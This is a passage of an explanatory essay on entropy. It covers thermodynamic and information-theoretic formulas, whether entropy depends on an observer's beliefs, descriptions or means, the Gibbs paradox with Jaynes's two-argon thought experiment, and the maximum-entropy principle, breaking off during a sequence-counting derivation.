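# Objective and epistemic readings of entropy, and what they mean for individuality

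## What entropy measures and what must be chosen to compute it

Physicists use entropy to explain why heat flows from hot things to cold ones, why gases mix and don't unmix, and how much work an engine can get out of a given amount of heat. In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain a message is before it arrives. The two quantities have almost the same formula, and people have argued for nearly a century over what the similarity means. Much of the argument is about whether entropy is a property of a piece of matter, as mass is, or of what somebody knows about that matter.

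The argument has spread beyond physics because researchers have used entropies to build measures of individuality, which are meant to quantify how far a cell, an animal or an ant colony shapes its own future. If two observers can assign different entropies to the same gas and both be right, perhaps they can also both be right when they disagree about whether something is an individual.

### Four formulas

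The German physicist Rudolf Clausius, in *Ueber verschiedene für die Anwendung bequeme Formen der Hauptgleichungen der mechanischen Wärmetheorie* (1865), made up the word from the Greek for transformation and shaped it to resemble "energy". His entropy is heat divided by temperature. When a body takes in a small amount of heat dQ at absolute temperature T, slowly enough that the process could run backwards, its entropy changes by

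dS = dQ/T.

Suppose 1,000 joules pass from a large body at 400 kelvin to a large body at 300 kelvin. The hot body loses 2.5 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cool one gains 3.3, so the total rises by about 0.8. Heat flowing the other way would lower the total and so violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Bais and Farmer (2007), in *The Physics of Information*, point out that a thermometer and a calorimeter (a device that measures heat) are enough to measure entropy differences. Measuring them this way doesn't involve atoms or probability.

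Atoms came in with the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Two beakers of water with the same volume and temperature look alike, though their molecules have different positions and velocities. The complete state of a system, down to each molecule, is its microstate. The coarser description that many microstates share, such as "a quarter of a litre at 20 degrees", is its macrostate. Boltzmann's entropy is

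S = k log W,

where W is the number of microstates in the macrostate, the logarithm is the natural one, and k is a constant of about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin that turns a count into Clausius's units. The logarithm is there because the numbers of arrangements of two separate systems multiply, while their entropies should add. The formula is on Boltzmann's tombstone in Vienna, although, as Bawden and Robinson (2014), in *A few exciting words*, note, it was Max Planck who first wrote it in that form.

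The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs let the microstates have unequal probabilities. If p is the probability of a microstate, and the sum runs over all of them, then

S = −k Σ p ln p.

When all W microstates are equally probable, each p is 1/W, the sum comes to ln W, and Gibbs's formula becomes Boltzmann's. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) explains that the two also give nearly the same value for a large system in thermal equilibrium, though they can differ away from equilibrium. A gas in a box has a definite microstate at any moment, whether or not anyone knows it, so it has a Boltzmann entropy once its possible microstates are divided into macrostates. Gibbs entropy is instead a property of a probability distribution, which the gas doesn't come with, so someone has to choose one and justify the choice.

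In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon, who was working on the transmission of messages, arrived at

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

with the sum over possible messages, or over the possible values of any variable. The result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none. By a much-repeated story, the mathematician John von Neumann told Shannon to call the quantity entropy because nobody knew what entropy was, which would give Shannon the upper hand in any debate. Bawden and Robinson report that some writers doubt it ever happened.

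Shannon's formula and Gibbs's differ only in their units. One bit corresponds to k ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so a laboratory measurement can be restated in bits. Chemists' tables give hydrogen gas at room temperature an entropy of about 131 joules per kelvin per mole. Dividing by the number of molecules in a mole, and then by k ln 2, gives roughly 23 bits per molecule. *What is entropy* (2024), a short course on the subject, sets out to explain this figure.

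### Shared information, with two coins

Shannon's entropy also yields a measure of how much two things have to do with each other. Toss two fair coins, X and Y, separately. Each has 1 bit of entropy, and a look at Y leaves X exactly as uncertain as before. The mutual information of X and Y is the drop in uncertainty about one that comes from learning the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. For the separate coins it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Now tape the coins together, same way up. X is still a fair coin, but anyone who sees Y knows X, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. It makes no difference which coin one looks at first: I(X;Y) and I(Y;X) are always equal.

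Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

If we untape the coins and toss them separately again, I(X;Y) is 0. A friend then looks at both coins and reports only "same" or "different", and we call this report Z. Z alone leaves the entropy of X at 1 bit, but Z and Y together determine X, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit. The opposite happens if the coins are taped together and Z is a photograph of the pair. The photograph already shows X, so looking at Y adds nothing, and conditioning on Z reduces the mutual information from 1 bit to 0. Conditioning on a third variable can therefore create shared information or remove it, and the formula doesn't determine which variables to include.

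### Variables and probabilities

None of these entropies is defined until someone has chosen the variables. Bais and Farmer give the example of a liquid that is cooled below its freezing point, sealed off, and then suddenly crystallises. Its thermodynamic entropy rises. The molecules now sit on a lattice, but the latent heat makes them vibrate more energetically, so more combinations of position and velocity are open to them than before. Counting only positions, on a grid too coarse to register the vibrations, gives a sharp drop in entropy instead. Both calculations are correct. Even Clausius's entropy requires a choice of variables, as Jaynes (1965) argued in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* using the example of a crystal that takes part in two different kinds of experiment.

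Gibbs's formula, Shannon's formula, and every measure derived from Shannon's also need a probability distribution. Clausius's ratio and Boltzmann's count do not, at least not explicitly. Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Entropy*, describe a disagreement about the simplest measure of information, the logarithm of the number of alternatives. Some hold that counting each alternative once already gives them all equal weight, which amounts to equal probability. Others reply that the concept of an alternative does not involve probability. The same question applies to Boltzmann's count, W.

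Boltzmann's count requires a decision about which microstates look the same from outside, and Goldstein and colleagues grant that no unique definition of this exists. They think this seldom matters for large systems, and a simple calculation supports them. If one physicist's macrostate contains a million times as many microstates as another's, their entropies differ by about 14k, while a mole of hydrogen has an entropy of about 10²⁵k. When a measure is computed on a dozen variables, the system is too small to make such differences negligible.

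### Three readings of the probabilities

On the epistemic reading, the probabilities used to compute an entropy express someone's information. *What is entropy* takes this view, treating entropy as the information we lack about a situation and could in principle learn. The American chemist G. N. Lewis held this view by 1930, and Bawden and Robinson quote him calling entropy "a subjective concept". Among people who read entropy this way, Frigg and Werndl distinguish those who think the same evidence obliges every rational person to hold the same probabilities from those who allow people to differ even then.

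On the frequentist reading, the probabilities are relative frequencies in a population or a long run. If someone kept drawing at random from an enormous stock of gas containers in different microstates, the probability of a microstate would be the share of draws that produced it. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) reports that Shannon regarded his own probabilities as objective and claimed no connection with thermodynamics. His view of probability fits the frequentist reading, but it would also fit a view on which a source of messages has a built-in tendency to produce some more often than others.

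On the physical reading, a system's state and laws fix its entropy, whatever anyone believes. Goldstein and colleagues defend this reading for Boltzmann's entropy. A gas is in one microstate, that microstate belongs to one macrostate, and the size of that macrostate determines the entropy.

### Three ways to depend on an observer

People who call entropy "observer-dependent" often leave unclear what they think it depends on. Adlam (2023), in *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?*, argues that an observer can enter through the probabilities in Gibbs's formula, the choice of macrostates in Boltzmann's, or, in thermodynamics, the set of variables an agent can manipulate, an idea that goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. These can be called dependence on belief, on description and on means. Dependence on belief means that the value changes with the observer's probabilities. Dependence on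 description means that it changes with the choice of variables, coarse-graining (the grouping of fine states into fewer, larger classes) or time scale. Dependence on means concerns the physical operations an agent can perform.

The 52 cards in a shuffled pack can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. If all the orders are equally likely, the entropy of the order is 225.6 bits.

If one player peeks at the top card, that player's entropy for the order falls to 219.9 bits, while the other players' stays at 225.6. A cheat who has seen the whole pack has an entropy of zero. The cards' order and the variable are the same for everyone, so the entropies differ only because the players' beliefs do. On the frequentist reading the peek makes no difference, because it doesn't change the share of shuffles that produce each order. *The thermodynamic meaning of negative entropy* (2010) describes the same situation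 in physics. Alice prepares a system in a state she knows exactly, Bob measures only its energy, and they assign it different entropies. The paper reconciles this with ordinary thermodynamics by using a "standard observer", who knows an agreed list of macroscopic quantities and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. Everyone then gets the same number, but only because they have agreed on whose ignorance to use.

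*Of dice and men. Subjective priors, gauge invariance, and nonequilibrium thermodynamics* (2013) argues that a system's entropy depends on priors, the probabilities one starts from, but that the second law can still be stated entirely in quantities that are the same whichever priors one adopts.

Another player has seen no cards and writes down only the colours, red or black, in order. There are about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences, which makes 48.8 bits. This player knows no more about the pack than anyone else who hasn't looked, but gets a smaller number because the colours describe the order in less detail. The remaining 176.8 bits are the uncertainty, for someone who knows the colours, about which red or black card lies at each place. Together the two parts make 225.6 bits, the value for the full order. The total doesn't depend on how one breaks a question into steps, a property that Frigg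 and Werndl call branching and list among the conditions that single out Shannon's formula. This player and one who asks about the full order therefore don't disagree, provided each says what their number describes.

Bawden and Robinson's own example is less clear-cut. One observer takes two beakers of water to be in the same macrostate. A second, with a better thermometer, finds one slightly warmer, assigns them to different macrostates and calculates a different entropy. The descriptions differ only because the second observer has a better thermometer.

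A purer case of dependence on means is a player with a machine that can only sort cards by suit. The machine turns a shuffled pack into four blocks of thirteen, with the ranks still jumbled within each block. This lowers the entropy of the order from 225.6 bits to about 130, and running the machine again will not lower it further. A machine that also sorted by rank could lower it to zero. If the first machine's owner is given a written list of the whole order, the entropy that depends on the owner's beliefs drops to zero, but the ranks are as hard to put in order as before. How far the cards can be sorted depends on the machine, and anyone can check it, whatever they believe about the cards.

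Entropy depends on belief only if the epistemic reading is correct, but the other two dependences remain either way. A frequentist who tallies a million shuffles still has to decide whether to count orders or colours. Defenders of the physical reading still have to say which microstates look alike, and Goldstein and colleagues concede that this puts an "anthropomorphic" element into Boltzmann's entropy. They deny that this makes the entropy subjective, arguing that people choose the question but the answer is objective. It is less obvious that this reply also works for a cell or a person. Measures of individuality need both a list of variables and a probability distribution, and most of them are mutual informations between a system's present state and its next one. It remains to be determined which of the three dependences these measures inherit from entropy, and which of those matter.

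## The Gibbs paradox: does entropy depend on what we can tell apart?

A partition divides a box in half, with one mole of neon on the left and one mole of argon on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone slides the partition out, and after a while both gases fill the whole box. The temperature, pressure and total energy haven't changed, but the entropy has gone up.

Clausius's ratio gives the amount, but it applies only to a process slow enough to run backwards, so one has to find a slow route between the same two states. Suppose each gas separately expands from volume V to 2V by pushing a piston, while a heat bath keeps it at temperature T. The energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature, so each gas must take in as much heat as it does work. The pressure of one mole is RT/V, where R, the gas constant, is k times the number of molecules in a mole, or about 8.31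 joules per kelvin. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from V to 2V, gives

Q = ∫ (RT/V) dV = RT ln 2.

Dividing by T gives R ln 2 for each gas and 2R ln 2, about 11.5 joules per kelvin, for the two together. Boltzmann's count gives the same result. Each molecule now has twice as many places to be, which adds k ln 2 per molecule, or one bit, the information needed to say which half of the container it is in.

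Mixing the gases slowly, using two pistons that each let one gas through and block the other, could deliver up to 2RT ln 2 of work, about 3.5 kilojoules at 300 kelvin. That is enough to lift an adult about five metres. Pulling out the partition causes the same rise in entropy but delivers none of this work.

With argon on both sides, pulling out the partition makes no measurable difference and sliding it back restores the original state, so the entropy change is zero.

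Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that 2R ln 2 doesn't depend on any property of neon or argon, so any two different gases give the same 11.5 joules per kelvin. For a series of pairs, each more alike than the one before, the entropy of mixing stays at 11.5 joules per kelvin until the last difference disappears, then drops to zero. Gibbs also imagined two gases that behave identically inside the box and differ only in some other environment. Every atom could then follow exactly the path it would have followed if the gases had been the same, yet the entropy would rise only if they were different.

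### A different puzzle with the same name

Textbooks also use "Gibbs paradox" for a problem about counting. *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox* (Tseng and Caticha, 2001) lists three separate questions that share the name. The counting problem arises when one treats every atom as an individual with its own label. The entropy of N atoms in a volume V then contains the term Nk ln V. When two such volumes are combined, the term becomes 2Nk ln 2V, which exceeds the sum of the two parts by 2Nk ln 2. This is the same 11.5 joules per kelvin, but here argon is mixing with argon, so the entropy change should be zero.

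The usual remedy is to divide the number of microstates by N!, the number of ways to rearrange N labels. This makes the entropy extensive, so twice as much gas has twice the entropy. *The Gibbs Paradox Revisited* (2010) distinguishes this statistical puzzle from the thermodynamic one. The distinction matters because dividing by N! doesn't remove the jump in the entropy of mixing, which is still zero for argon with argon and 11.5 for any two gases that differ, however slightly.

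### Two kinds of argon

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the best-known argument that the jump is harmless. In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), he credits the argument to Gibbs's early work and thinks later physicists missed it because Gibbs wrote one crucial sentence badly.

The argument starts from what it means to undo the mixing. With neon and argon, "restoring the original state" means getting the neon back to the left and the argon back to the right, which takes work. With argon on both sides, it only means sliding the partition back in, because the atoms don't each have to return to the side they started on. So when two gases become exactly the same, what people mean by "restore" changes suddenly, but the atoms need not undergo any sudden change.

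Jaynes then uses an example to show that this has physical consequences. Suppose there are two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, which no present-day experiment can distinguish. A chemist happens to fill the left half of the box with pure A1 and the right half with pure A2, then removes the partition. The chemist puts the entropy of mixing at zero, and every measurement anyone can make is consistent with this.

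In the next century someone discovers whifnium, an imaginary element that dissolves A2 but not A1. Chemists can now prepare bottles of each kind on purpose. They put a whifnium piston next to the partition and remove the partition. A2 seeps through the piston until its pressure is equal on both sides. A1 can't get through, so it slowly pushes the piston to the right until A1 fills the box. With one mole of each kind at 300 kelvin, this produces RT ln 2 of work, about 1.7 kilojoules. That is only half of the work predicted from the entropy of mixing, because A2 spread out without doing any. To get the other half, the chemists need whafnium, a later discovery that lets A1 through and blocks A2. With one piston of each element, moving in opposite directions, they get the full 3.5 kilojoules.

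They now assign 11.5 joules per kelvin to the free mixing of A1 and A2, to which their predecessors correctly assigned zero. Anyone who doesn't use the new pistons can still assign zero and predict every experiment correctly.

Someone who has the pistons can also appear to violate the second law in front of an observer who has never heard of them. The observer sees argon with the same temperature, pressure and energy before and after, but the heat bath has lost 3.5 kilojoules, all of which has turned into work. The total entropy seems to have fallen by 11.5 joules per kelvin. A third person, who knows that A2 is itself a mixture, could fool them both. Jaynes concludes that the second law should be worded more carefully, to say that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables that define it. If an experimenter ever sees entropy fall, it is sensible to look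 for a variable that has been left out.

### One crystal, several entropies

Jaynes had already called entropy "anthropomorphic" in a 1965 paper, where his example was a real crystal, Rochelle salt, which becomes electrically polarised when squeezed. In one set of experiments, a physicist controls the crystal's temperature and pressure and finds an entropy that is a function of those two variables. In another, the physicist works with temperature, one component of the strain (how far the crystal is sheared out of shape) and one component of the electric polarisation, and finds an entropy that is a function of those three. Neither function is more correctly called "the entropy of the crystal" than the other.

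A description that fixed every degree of freedom of a crystal would leave a single microstate, and because the logarithm of one is zero, Boltzmann's formula would give every crystal the same entropy, zero. That quantity would be useless, so we can't explain the different results by saying that each experiment used only some of the crystal's degrees of freedom and that its true entropy is a function of all of them.

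### What the discovery of whifnium changed

In the crystal example, only the description changes. The argon example is harder to interpret because three things change at once: chemists learn that there are two kinds of argon, add variables to their description, and get a piston. Jaynes stresses the learning. He remarks that the number of fish a person catches is an objective fact, yet it depends on what that person knows about fish. He thinks the work one can get out of a gas likewise depends on "subjective" information about its microstate.

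One can test this by changing a chemist's beliefs but not the equipment. Suppose a chemist who has no whifnium learns from a reliable letter that argon comes in two kinds. The chemist still can't get more work out of the box than before.

Bhattacharjee, Ray and Šafránek (2025) analyse this case quantitatively in *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems*. Particles of two colours sit on the two sides of a box. An observer called Rick can count how many of each colour are on each side. Three versions of another observer, Morty, can count the particles on each side but can't see their colours. The first Morty knows how many blue particles there are in total, the second knows only that two colours exist, and the third doesn't know that colours exist. Learning that they exist raises the entropy a Morty assigns by k ln 2 per particle. This increase is the same before and after mixing,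 so all three Mortys find an entropy change of zero when equal numbers start on each side. They also extract the same amount of work as each other. Rick extracts about 0.8NkT ln 2 more than they do for N particles of an ideal gas, where T is a temperature calculated from Morty's entropy rather than the temperature of a heat bath.

The result for the Morty who has never heard of colours requires some assumptions, and one of them, that a particle's energy doesn't depend on its colour, is false of many real systems. Within those limits, the calculation shows fairly clearly that Morty's beliefs affect the entropy he writes down, while what he can measure determines the work he gets.

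One can also change the equipment without changing anyone's beliefs. A technician who has never heard of A1 and A2, and who picks up a whifnium piston by mistake, will still see it move. Knowledge matters because it lets people build the piston on purpose and fill the bottles so that the result repeats. Jaynes had written in 1965 that the number of microstates in a macrostate measures both the experimenter's ignorance of the microstate and the experimenter's degree of control over it. The argon story supports the control interpretation much better than the ignorance one. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, reach a similar conclusion about a wider set of arguments, including those of Maxwell and Jaynes. They think these arguments make thermodynamics relative to an agent's resources but not centred on human beings.

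Whether an observer can tell two gases apart depends on the details of the equipment. Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020), in *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, consider two quantum gases that differ only in spin, and an observer who has no access to spin. This observer can get work from the difference in quantum physics, though not in classical physics. The wavefunction of identical particles has to obey a symmetry rule when two of them trade both position and spin, so a hidden difference in spin affects how the positions are correlated. For example, two identical photons that meet at a half-silvered mirror always leave by the same exit, while two with opposite polarisations leave by different exits half the time, so someone who only counts photons at each exit can detect the difference.

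For a thin gas with a mole of each kind, Yadin and colleagues' formula implies that the entropy of mixing is only about 28k lower for an observer without access to spin than for a fully informed one, out of a total of roughly 8 × 10²³k. But the necessary operations may be as hard to carry out as universal quantum computation. The Mortys gain no entropy of mixing, because they can only count the particles in each half of the box.

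### Is the old value simply wrong?

The Vienna mathematician Arnold Neumaier, in *Entropy and knowledge*, finds Jaynes's analysis unconvincing. An engineer calculates the entropy of a glass of water from its temperature, pressure and volume, and none of these inputs describes anyone's knowledge. If the water contains an unusual amount of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, a calculation for ordinary water may give the wrong entropy, and measurements can reveal the error. Neumaier thinks this shows only that the model was inadequate. A model without friction will also give the wrong energy for a damped oscillator, such as a pendulum slowed by friction, but no one would say that the energy depends on what the physicist knows. By the same reasoning, it was always a mistake to assign zero entropy to the mixing of A1 and A2, even when nobody had the equipment to notice.

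The best reply is that the frictionless model already fails in its user's own experiments, where the pendulum visibly slows down, whereas the one-argon model passes every test until somebody brings in a new substance. If an adequate model had to agree with every experiment anyone could ever devise, nobody would know the entropy of anything, because argon might always have another hidden difference. If it only has to agree with the experiments under consideration, the correct value was zero for the old experiments and is 11.5 for the new ones.

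Neumaier comes close to granting this. He defines a physical system partly by which quantities are accessible, and says that a coarser description describes a *different* system. On that definition, the chemists before and after the discovery of whifnium are studying two systems, each with its own entropy, so entropy still depends on the description. The case of the Mortys gives him some support, because they have different beliefs but the same accessible quantities, and they agree on every change in entropy.

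The objection does succeed against the view that entropy depends on belief. Once whifnium pistons are in use, a chemist is wrong to keep believing that there is only one kind of argon and to predict that no work will come out of the box.

Some physicists still want a solution that leaves observers out. *Resolving the Gibbs Paradox through Local Free Space and Collision Potential* (2026) proposes a classical physical mechanism for the entropy of mixing that gives zero for identical gases. The paper acknowledges that it is still difficult to measure how much of an entropy increase is due to mixing alone, so experiment is unlikely to settle the question soon.

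### The appeal to quantum mechanics

Many textbooks say that quantum mechanics solved the paradox. Swapping two identical quantum particles doesn't produce a new state, so counting swapped arrangements separately gives a total that is too high by a factor of N!, where N is the number of particles. *Statistical mechanics from quantum envariance and exchange symmetry* (2025) is a recent example of this answer, which deals with the counting problem.

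Quantum mechanics removes the jump for some gases. The internal states of two particles can partly overlap, as when two spins point in slightly different directions. *Colloquium* (2026), a review of quantum information processing with identical particles, describes how the entropy of mixing then rises smoothly from zero for identical states to k ln 2 per particle for fully distinct ones. But two isotopes of argon are fully distinct in the quantum sense, however similar they are chemically, so the full 11.5 joules per kelvin applies to them. The same is true of A1 and A2, and quantum theory doesn't explain why a value of zero worked well for chemists before whifnium.

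The plainest reason to think that the counting problem never needed quantum mechanics is that it also arises for particles too large for quantum effects to matter. Milk is a suspension of fat droplets, and Tseng and Caticha point out that under an electron microscope no two droplets are exactly alike. The ordinary thermodynamics of milk still works, including the factor of N!. *Testing the Foundations of Classical Entropy* (2015) makes a similar point about colloids, which are small particles suspended in a liquid. A laboratory could in effect make them in a continuous range of colours from red to blue. On Gibbs's account, the entropy of such a suspension switches from one form to the other when we decide to stop distinguishing red from blue.

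In 1965 Jaynes still thought that quantum statistics had resolved the paradox. By 1992 he had changed his mind, and he admitted that he had taught the error for most of his career. His new argument builds on one by the physicist Wolfgang Pauli and starts from Clausius's ratio dQ/T, which compares states of a closed system. Because the number of particles N never changes in such a system, the ratio can't determine how entropy depends on N, and one can add any function of N to the entropy without contradicting any heat measurement. If one also requires that twice as much gas have twice the entropy, the added function has to contain −Nk ln N, which for large N is the main part of −k ln N!. So the N! factor comes from a requirement that physicists impose, and they have to impose it in quantum statistics as well.

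Others reject the premise that identical classical particles are indistinguishable. *The Gibbs Paradox Revisited* argues that two such particles are always in different places, so ignoring their permutations ignores real physical differences. *The Gibbs Paradox and the Distinguishability of Identical Particles* (2010) accepts that swapping two particles produces a new microstate and attributes the paradox to the assumption that thermodynamic and statistical entropy are the same concept. *Demonstration and resolution of the Gibbs paradox of the first kind* (2013) also treats the particles as distinguishable, but adds the uncertainty about which of the universe's many identical particles are in the vessel. If the universe contains M of them, and M is enormous, there are roughly Mᴺ/N! ways to select the N particles in the vessel, which brings in the factor N! without quantum mechanics.

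The quantum account of atoms still gives the right factor for argon, but it can't be the general explanation if milk needs the same factor.

### Two classical derivations

Tseng and Caticha get N! from the property that made the entropies of the shuffled pack add up, namely that a total uncertainty doesn't depend on how one breaks the question into steps. Put all the microstates that differ only by a permutation of the particles into one group. Each group has N! members, all equally probable, so

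S(microstates) = S(groups) + k ln N!.

Both entropies are correct, but they measure different missing information. The first is about which particle is where, and the second is about the arrangement regardless of which particle is which. While the number of particles stays fixed, either works for thermodynamics. When particles move between a liquid and its vapour, or take part in a reaction, only the second gives the right equilibrium, because these experiments measure how many particles moved, not which ones.

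If a better experiment reveals two kinds, with N particles of each, the new groups allow permutations only within a kind, so each has N! × N! members instead of (2N)!. The two group entropies of the mixed gas then differ by k ln[(2N)!/(N!)²], which for large N is very nearly 2Nk ln 2, the entropy of mixing. This also accounts for the jump, because however alike the two kinds become, the two groupings remain different ways of sorting the same microstates until the physicist abandons one. The derivation proves that N! can come from grouping alone, and the choice of groups depends on the experiment. Tseng and Caticha close with the Dutch physicist Nico van Kampen's remark that what counts is whether particles are identical "in the eyes of the beholder".

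Zhang (2026), in *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle*, does not use N! at all. With two atoms on each side of the partition, there is only one way to assign the four atoms to sides if they are of two kinds and we know which kind is on the left. Removing the partition raises the number to 2⁴, or 16. If all four are argon, we don't know which two are on the left, so there are six possibilities even before the partition is removed. For N atoms on each side the number is (2N)!/(N!)². Zhang gives all of these equal probability, which adds about 2Nk ln 2 to the initial entropy and cancels the spurious rise. The cancellation isn't exact, since 16 is more than six, but for a mole on each side the remainder is a few dozen k, far too small to measure.

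Zhang interprets the extra term as ignorance and obtains the same result from the maximum-entropy principle. The count doesn't require that interpretation, since a frequentist could say that someone who filled the box repeatedly would get every division of the atoms equally often. Zhang also says that an observer who knew which side each argon atom started on could extract work, but here too only with the right apparatus, a membrane that recognises individual atoms.

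The drawback of Zhang's method is that entropies no longer add. Two sealed boxes that each hold a mole of argon have a joint entropy 11.5 joules per kelvin greater than the sum of their separate entropies, even if they are in different cities, because nobody knows which atoms are in which box. No experiment on the sealed boxes could detect the difference. But chemists who want to list one entropy per mole and multiply it by the amount of gas will prefer to keep dividing by N!.

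## The maximum-entropy principle: probabilities from stated information

Zhang gave every division of the argon atoms the same probability because nothing known about the gas favoured one division over another. That rule doesn't help when a little is known, for example that a die's rolls average 4.5 instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Jaynes (1957) proposed the maximum-entropy principle in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*. Under this principle, one adopts the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit the stated information, which covers both cases.

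Any other distribution that fits the information has lower entropy, and so expresses more certainty than the information supports. Jaynes called the maximum-entropy distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". He also proposed treating statistical mechanics, which derives thermodynamics from the behavior of atoms, as an example of this kind of inference. On that view, its results are the best estimates possible from the information, whether or not they agree with experiment.

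### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes later illustrated the principle with a die. Suppose we know only that it has six faces and that its average roll is 4.5. Many distributions fit. The die might land on four half the time and five the other half, or on one 30% of the time and six 70%.

We want the probabilities p₁ to p₆ that maximise H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ i pᵢ = 4.5. (The natural logarithm gives H in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.) The usual method, due to Lagrange, is to add each condition to H with an adjustable multiplier in front:

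L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ i pᵢ − 4.5).

At the maximum the derivative of L with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 + α + λi = 0, so pᵢ = e^(λi)/Z,

where Z = e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^(6λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. All that remains is to find the λ that makes the mean 4.5, which takes a little trial and error. It is about 0.371, so each face is 1.45 times as probable as the one before. From one to six, the probabilities are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. The entropy is 1.614 nats, down from ln 6 = 1.792 for a fair die.

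There is only one such maximum. If two different distributions tied for it, their average would also have mean 4.5 and would have more entropy than either. (Uniqueness can fail in richer settings. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, generalises the principle to first-order logic, where there may be no single distribution of greatest entropy.)

The same step works for a molecule. Replace the number of spots by the energy Eᵢ of each of its states, and suppose we know only the mean energy U. The answer is again an exponential, by custom with a minus sign:

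pᵢ = e^(−βEᵢ)/Z.

Substituting this distribution into the entropy gives S = k(ln Z + βU). If the energy levels stay fixed, a small rise dU in the mean energy raises S by kβ dU. The added energy is then all heat, so by Clausius's ratio the entropy rises by dU/T. Equating the two gives β = 1/kT, and we have the Boltzmann distribution, from which physicists calculate most of the equilibrium properties of matter. In this distribution, a state with kT more energy than another is about 0.37 times as probable.

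The maximum-entropy derivation of the Boltzmann distribution needs impressively little input, but it isn't the only one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes an older derivation, essentially Boltzmann's, in his notebook page *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). It considers a small system in contact with a vast environment, fixes their total energy, and treats all microstates of the whole as equally probable. As the small system's energy rises, the number of microstates available to the environment falls exponentially, to a good approximation. This gives the same formula without referring to anyone's knowledge, so the success of the Boltzmann distribution is not by itself evidence for the epistemic reading.

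### What "objective" means here

Jaynes called his version of statistical mechanics subjective in 1957, but he spent much of his career insisting that its probabilities were objective. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) explains how they can be both. The probabilities are subjective in that they describe a state of knowledge, which no experiment on the die could measure, but objective in that they don't depend on the personality of whoever calculates them. His basic requirement is that people with the same prior information should assign the same probabilities, and they must then get the same entropy.

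The "personalistic" school of the statistician Leonard Savage rejects this requirement, and Jaynes thought that its probabilities belonged to psychology.

People with different information should assign different probabilities. Jaynes imagines a Mr A, who knows some averages, and a Mr B, who knows one more. Mr B's entropy can't be higher than Mr A's, because Mr B maximises over a smaller set of distributions. If Mr A knows only that the die has six faces, he gets 1.792 nats. Mr B, who also knows the mean, gets 1.614, as must anyone else with exactly the same information. Lairez (2023), in *Thermostatistics, information, subjectivity, why is this association so disturbing?*, defends the same position for the entropy of gases, arguing that the observer plays a role but the observer's identity doesn't matter.

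The calculation can use only information that Jaynes called "testable", meaning that there is a procedure for determining whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "The mean is 4.5" is testable, but "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the mean might be high" is not, even if Jones is a good judge of dice.

None of this explains why one should maximise entropy rather than some other quantity. Three justifications have had the most influence.

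### Consistency axioms

In 1968 Jaynes thought someone could probably prove rigorously that no other formula would do. John Shore and Rodney Johnson published what looked like the proof in 1980. They set out four requirements for any method that picks a distribution by maximising something. The method must give a single answer. Relabelling the alternatives must only relabel the probabilities. Handling separate subsets of the alternatives one at a time must give the same result as handling them all at once, and the same must hold for independent systems. Shore and Johnson concluded that only Shannon's entropy, or a quantity that peaks at the same distribution, meets all four requirements. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) reviews the requirements and the long argument that followed.

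The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink showed in the 1990s that the requirements as stated admit a family of formulas, one for each positive value of a number q, with Shannon's at q = 1. Jizba and Korbel reached the same conclusion in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018). Choosing q = 2 means minimizing Σ pᵢ². For the die with mean 4.5, the probabilities then rise in equal steps, from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six, instead of by equal factors as they do with Shannon's formula. We will call this the straight-line distribution.

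The dispute is about the fourth requirement, which two dice can illustrate. Suppose each die averages 4, and we know nothing about any connection between them. Maximising Shannon's entropy makes them independent. With q = 2, each die considered alone gets the same probabilities as if the other didn't exist, so on a loose reading the requirement holds. But the chance of a double one is 0.4%, whereas multiplying the separate chances gives 0.9%, so the method has introduced a correlation that wasn't in the stated information.

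Korbel reports that Steve Pressé and colleagues regard such correlations as a bias the data don't justify. Korbel thinks independence is also information, so one shouldn't assume it when one knows only the separate averages. Pressé's answer is surely right for two dice in different rooms, but that is because we already know that dice in different rooms don't affect each other. The axioms single out Shannon's formula only if we agree to assume there is no connection when we have no information about one.

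Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2025), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, add the requirement that nobody should be able to infer q from a uniform distribution. This narrows the family to Rényi entropy, a close relative of Shannon's that still contains q, so the requirement doesn't determine a single formula.

### Counting sequences

Jaynes's own justification, which he later called the concentration theorem, rests on counting the orders in which each result can occur. In Korbel's example, five throws of a die add up to 19. A six, a five, a four, a three and a one can come in 120 orders, but four fours and a three can come in only five. If all sequences are equally likely, the first result is 24 times as probable as the second.

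For M throws in which face i comes up mᵢ times, the number of orders is

W = M!/(m₁! m₂! … m₆!).

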